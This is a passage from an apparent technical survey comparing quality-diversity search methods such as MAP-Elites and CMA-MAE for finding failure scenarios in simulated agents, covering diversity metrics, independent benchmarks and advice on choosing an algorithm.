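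A fairer comparison scores all methods on a grid that none of them used during the search. *Dominated Novelty Search* (2025) does this for MAP-Elites by moving its solutions to a separate, randomly drawn grid. This removes the advantage of searching on the grid that determines the score, but the tester still has to choose the number of cells.

Neither metric measures realism, because a failure of the arm in an impossible scene counts as much as one in a realistic scene. A tester has to check realism separately, for instance by asking people to judge a random sample of the elites.

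### Scoring a collection without a grid

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis use the Vendi Score, which estimates how many clearly different scenarios a collection contains. It starts from a table of similarities between all pairs, where 1 means identical and 0 means completely different. The score is

exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ),

where λ₁, λ₂, … are the eigenvalues of this table after dividing it by the number of scenarios. Two identical crashes have a score of 1, and two completely different ones have a score of 2. With a similarity of 0.5, the score is 1.75.

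The Vendi Score and coverage can rank methods differently. On the image-composition task, CMA-MAEGA covered slightly more cells than SQUAD (5.85% against 5.68%) but had a lower Vendi Score (3.9 against 5.5). Hedayatian and Nikolaidis explain that CMA-MAEGA filled a small region densely, while SQUAD's images were further apart.

The quality-weighted Vendi Score multiplies the Vendi Score by the average objective value, so finding an extra failure can lower it. A single crash with f = 1 scores 1. Adding a mild failure with f = 0.2 and a similarity of 0.8 to the crash raises the Vendi Score to 1.38 but lowers the average to 0.6, which reduces the weighted score to 0.83. The Soft QD Score never falls when a scenario is added. Neither score requires dividing the space into cells, but the tester still has to decide how quickly similarity falls with distance.

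Simple distances can also be misleading. Suppose one collection has 50 copies of each of two crashes at opposite ends of a line, and another has 100 crashes spread evenly along it. The average distance between pairs is 0.51 of the line's length in the first collection and 0.34 in the second, although the second is more varied. Chu and colleagues use such a distance as one of three diversity metrics, along with coverage of the parameter space and the similarity of the agent's trajectories. Their printed formula also divides the sum over all pairs by the number of scenarios instead of the number of pairs, so it favours methods that find more failures, even if they are no more varied.

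Putze, de Graaff and colleagues address such problems for automated driving in *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* (2026). They list properties that a diversity score should have, then construct four candidate scores and prove which properties they satisfy. The scores use distances between the trajectories of all the vehicles. One of these distances, dynamic time warping, stretches or compresses time to match two trajectories, so the same manoeuvre performed at different speeds can count as similar.

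These scores apply to traffic scenarios that satisfy a set of rules, such as one car driving slower than another for ten seconds and at least as fast for the next ten. Computing them doesn't require a grid or a full description of all possible scenarios. But they measure only variety, so a tester still needs separate measures of severity and realism.

### Benchmarks by other researchers

Researchers who introduce a method usually choose the tasks, grids and settings used to test it, so comparisons by others are a useful check. Schrum and Crosby made such a comparison, using an existing software library to run MAP-Elites, CMA-ME and CMA-MAE on rocket designs with 11 parameters. The objective was to reach a similar altitude in three different winds. CMA-ME found the widest variety of designs, and the researchers were surprised that it beat its successor, CMA-MAE. This may be because CMA-ME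 always ranks designs that fill new cells first, but the study does not establish the cause.

They also built and launched some of the rockets. Most flew well enough, but a few behaved unexpectedly. Stiff engine hooks had forced them to mount the motors further back than in the simulation, which seems to have affected the flights. Even a carefully chosen simulated scenario can turn out differently in reality because of a detail that nobody modelled.

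In *Quality with Just Enough Diversity in Evolutionary Policy Search*, Templier, Grillotti and colleagues (2024) compared their own method with four older algorithms. Cully, a member of the team, had co-developed PGA-MAP-Elites, but no one on the team co-wrote the papers that introduced CMA-ME and CMA-MAE. The table gives the median score of the best policy found, where higher is better.

| Task | MAP-Elites | CMA-ME | CMA-MAE | PGA-MAP-Elites |
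|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze B | −202 | −190 | −182 | −207 |
| Maze C | −206 | −236 | −167 | −211 |
| Half-Cheetah | 1,927 | 1,382 | 2,089 | 3,871 |
| Walker | 2,114 | 2,159 | 2,214 | 2,273 |
| Ant robot in a maze | −5,064 | −5,145 | −5,487 | −5,059 |

CMA-MAE is the best of the four algorithms in the two simple mazes but the worst with the Ant robot, although it led on every benchmark in the paper that introduced it. CMA-ME does worse than MAP-Elites on three of the five tasks. However, these scores measure only the best policy each algorithm found, and an algorithm can find a good policy while leaving most of its archive empty. Some of the differences are small, and the walking tasks had as few as five runs per method.

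MAP-Elites also beat every version of CMA-ME on two of Cully's six tasks, but Cully deliberately chose grid sizes at which MAP-Elites usually does well. No independent benchmark seems to compare how well these algorithms find agents' failures.

### The variants side by side

A tester can use some of the methods in the next table together, adding a generator, a repair step and a surrogate to almost any of the search algorithms.

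| Variant | Scenario parameters | Gradients needed | Budget in the studies | Strongest comparison within one study | Effect on realism | Main way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 9 | No | 10,000 scenarios | Joystick: 62.8% coverage, random sampling 22.3% | None | Slow with many parameters |
| CMA-ME | 20 to about 100 | No | 10,000 to 50,000 evaluations | Hearthstone: QD-score 63,396, MAP-Elites 30,122 | None | Leaves good regions early |
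| CMA-MAE | 25 to 100; diagonal version about 20,000 | No | 800 scenes to 5.4 million evaluations | Sphere: 83.3% coverage, line operator 60.4% | None | Thresholds rise too slowly in short runs |
| Discount Model Search | 100 | No | 540 evaluations per iteration | Sphere, ten measures: 89.2% coverage, Density Descent Search 60.1% | None | Errors in the learned thresholds |
| CMA-MEGA and CMA-MAEGA | 100 to 9,216 | Exact | 370,000 evaluations, 30,000 gradients | Sphere: 100% coverage, line operator 14.3% | None without a penalty | Ill-conditioned problems |
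| CMA-MEGA with estimated gradients | About 20,000 | Estimated | 1 million rollouts | Walker: QD-score 1,437,000, MAP-Elites 448,000 | None | Uses up rollouts on estimates |
| Latent-space search | 32 | No | 10,000 scenes | Mario: QD-score 777, random sampling 385 | Scenes more typical of the training data | Misses scenes the generator cannot produce |
| Repair | Layouts of 150 tiles | No | 10,000 kitchens | Zelda: 100% playable, 24.3% without repair | Enforces written rules | Slow on large layouts |
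| Gaussian-process surrogate | 2 to 16 | No | 1,000 to 1,250 simulations | Wing: QD-score 2,207, MAP-Elites 2,059 with 40 times the budget | None | Many parameters or abrupt outcomes |
| Neural surrogate | 256 wall-or-floor choices | No | 10,000 to 100,000 scenarios | Mazes: 33,930 evaluations match 100,000 with MAP-Elites | None | Misses failures that it underrates |

Only the joystick result in the comparison column comes from a search for failures. Numbers in different rows are not comparable, because the tasks, grids and budgets differ. Even on the same benchmark, the sphere with 100 parameters, CMA-MAE covered 83.3%, 81.0% and 64% of the grid in three studies. The 64% run used less than half as many evaluations as the 83.3% run.

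### Choosing a variant

The first step is to divide the number of available rollouts by the number each scenario needs. For example, a tester with 10,000 rollouts might set aside a quarter for re-testing and run ten for each new scenario, which leaves enough for 750 scenarios. The other 2,500 rollouts would give 250 elites ten more runs each.

A Gaussian-process surrogate suits a budget of about 1,000 scenarios with up to ten parameters, if outcomes change fairly smoothly. BOP-Elites is the best option when the measures depend on the agent's run. For layouts with hundreds of choices, a neural surrogate makes more sense if simulations are slow enough to justify the training time and the tester can run several thousand of them.

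For a few dozen parameters and 10,000 or more scenarios, MAP-Elites with the line operator is a sensible baseline. It is easy to implement and works well on machines that finish at different times. CMA-MAE is worth trying alongside it, especially when many scenarios have the same score, but short runs need a higher learning rate than the benchmark default. CMA-ME can be useful when filling new cells matters most. Because rankings change from task to task, a short trial of two or three algorithms on the tester's own simulator is better evidence than published rankings.

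CMA-MAEGA is the reasonable choice when exact gradients are available for the objective and all the measures, though CMA-MEGA may do better in short runs. Without exact gradients, the diagonal version of CMA-MAE can handle thousands of parameters, and estimated gradients are worth considering if rollouts are fast. Tjanaka and colleagues' Discount Model Search suits archives with ten or more measures.

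Whether to use a generator or a repair step depends on the scenarios, not the budget. If nearly any setting of a few explicit parameters gives a sensible scene, searching those parameters directly is simpler and reaches more combinations. A generator helps when most random scenes would be nonsense, and repair helps when the tester can write down what makes a scene valid.
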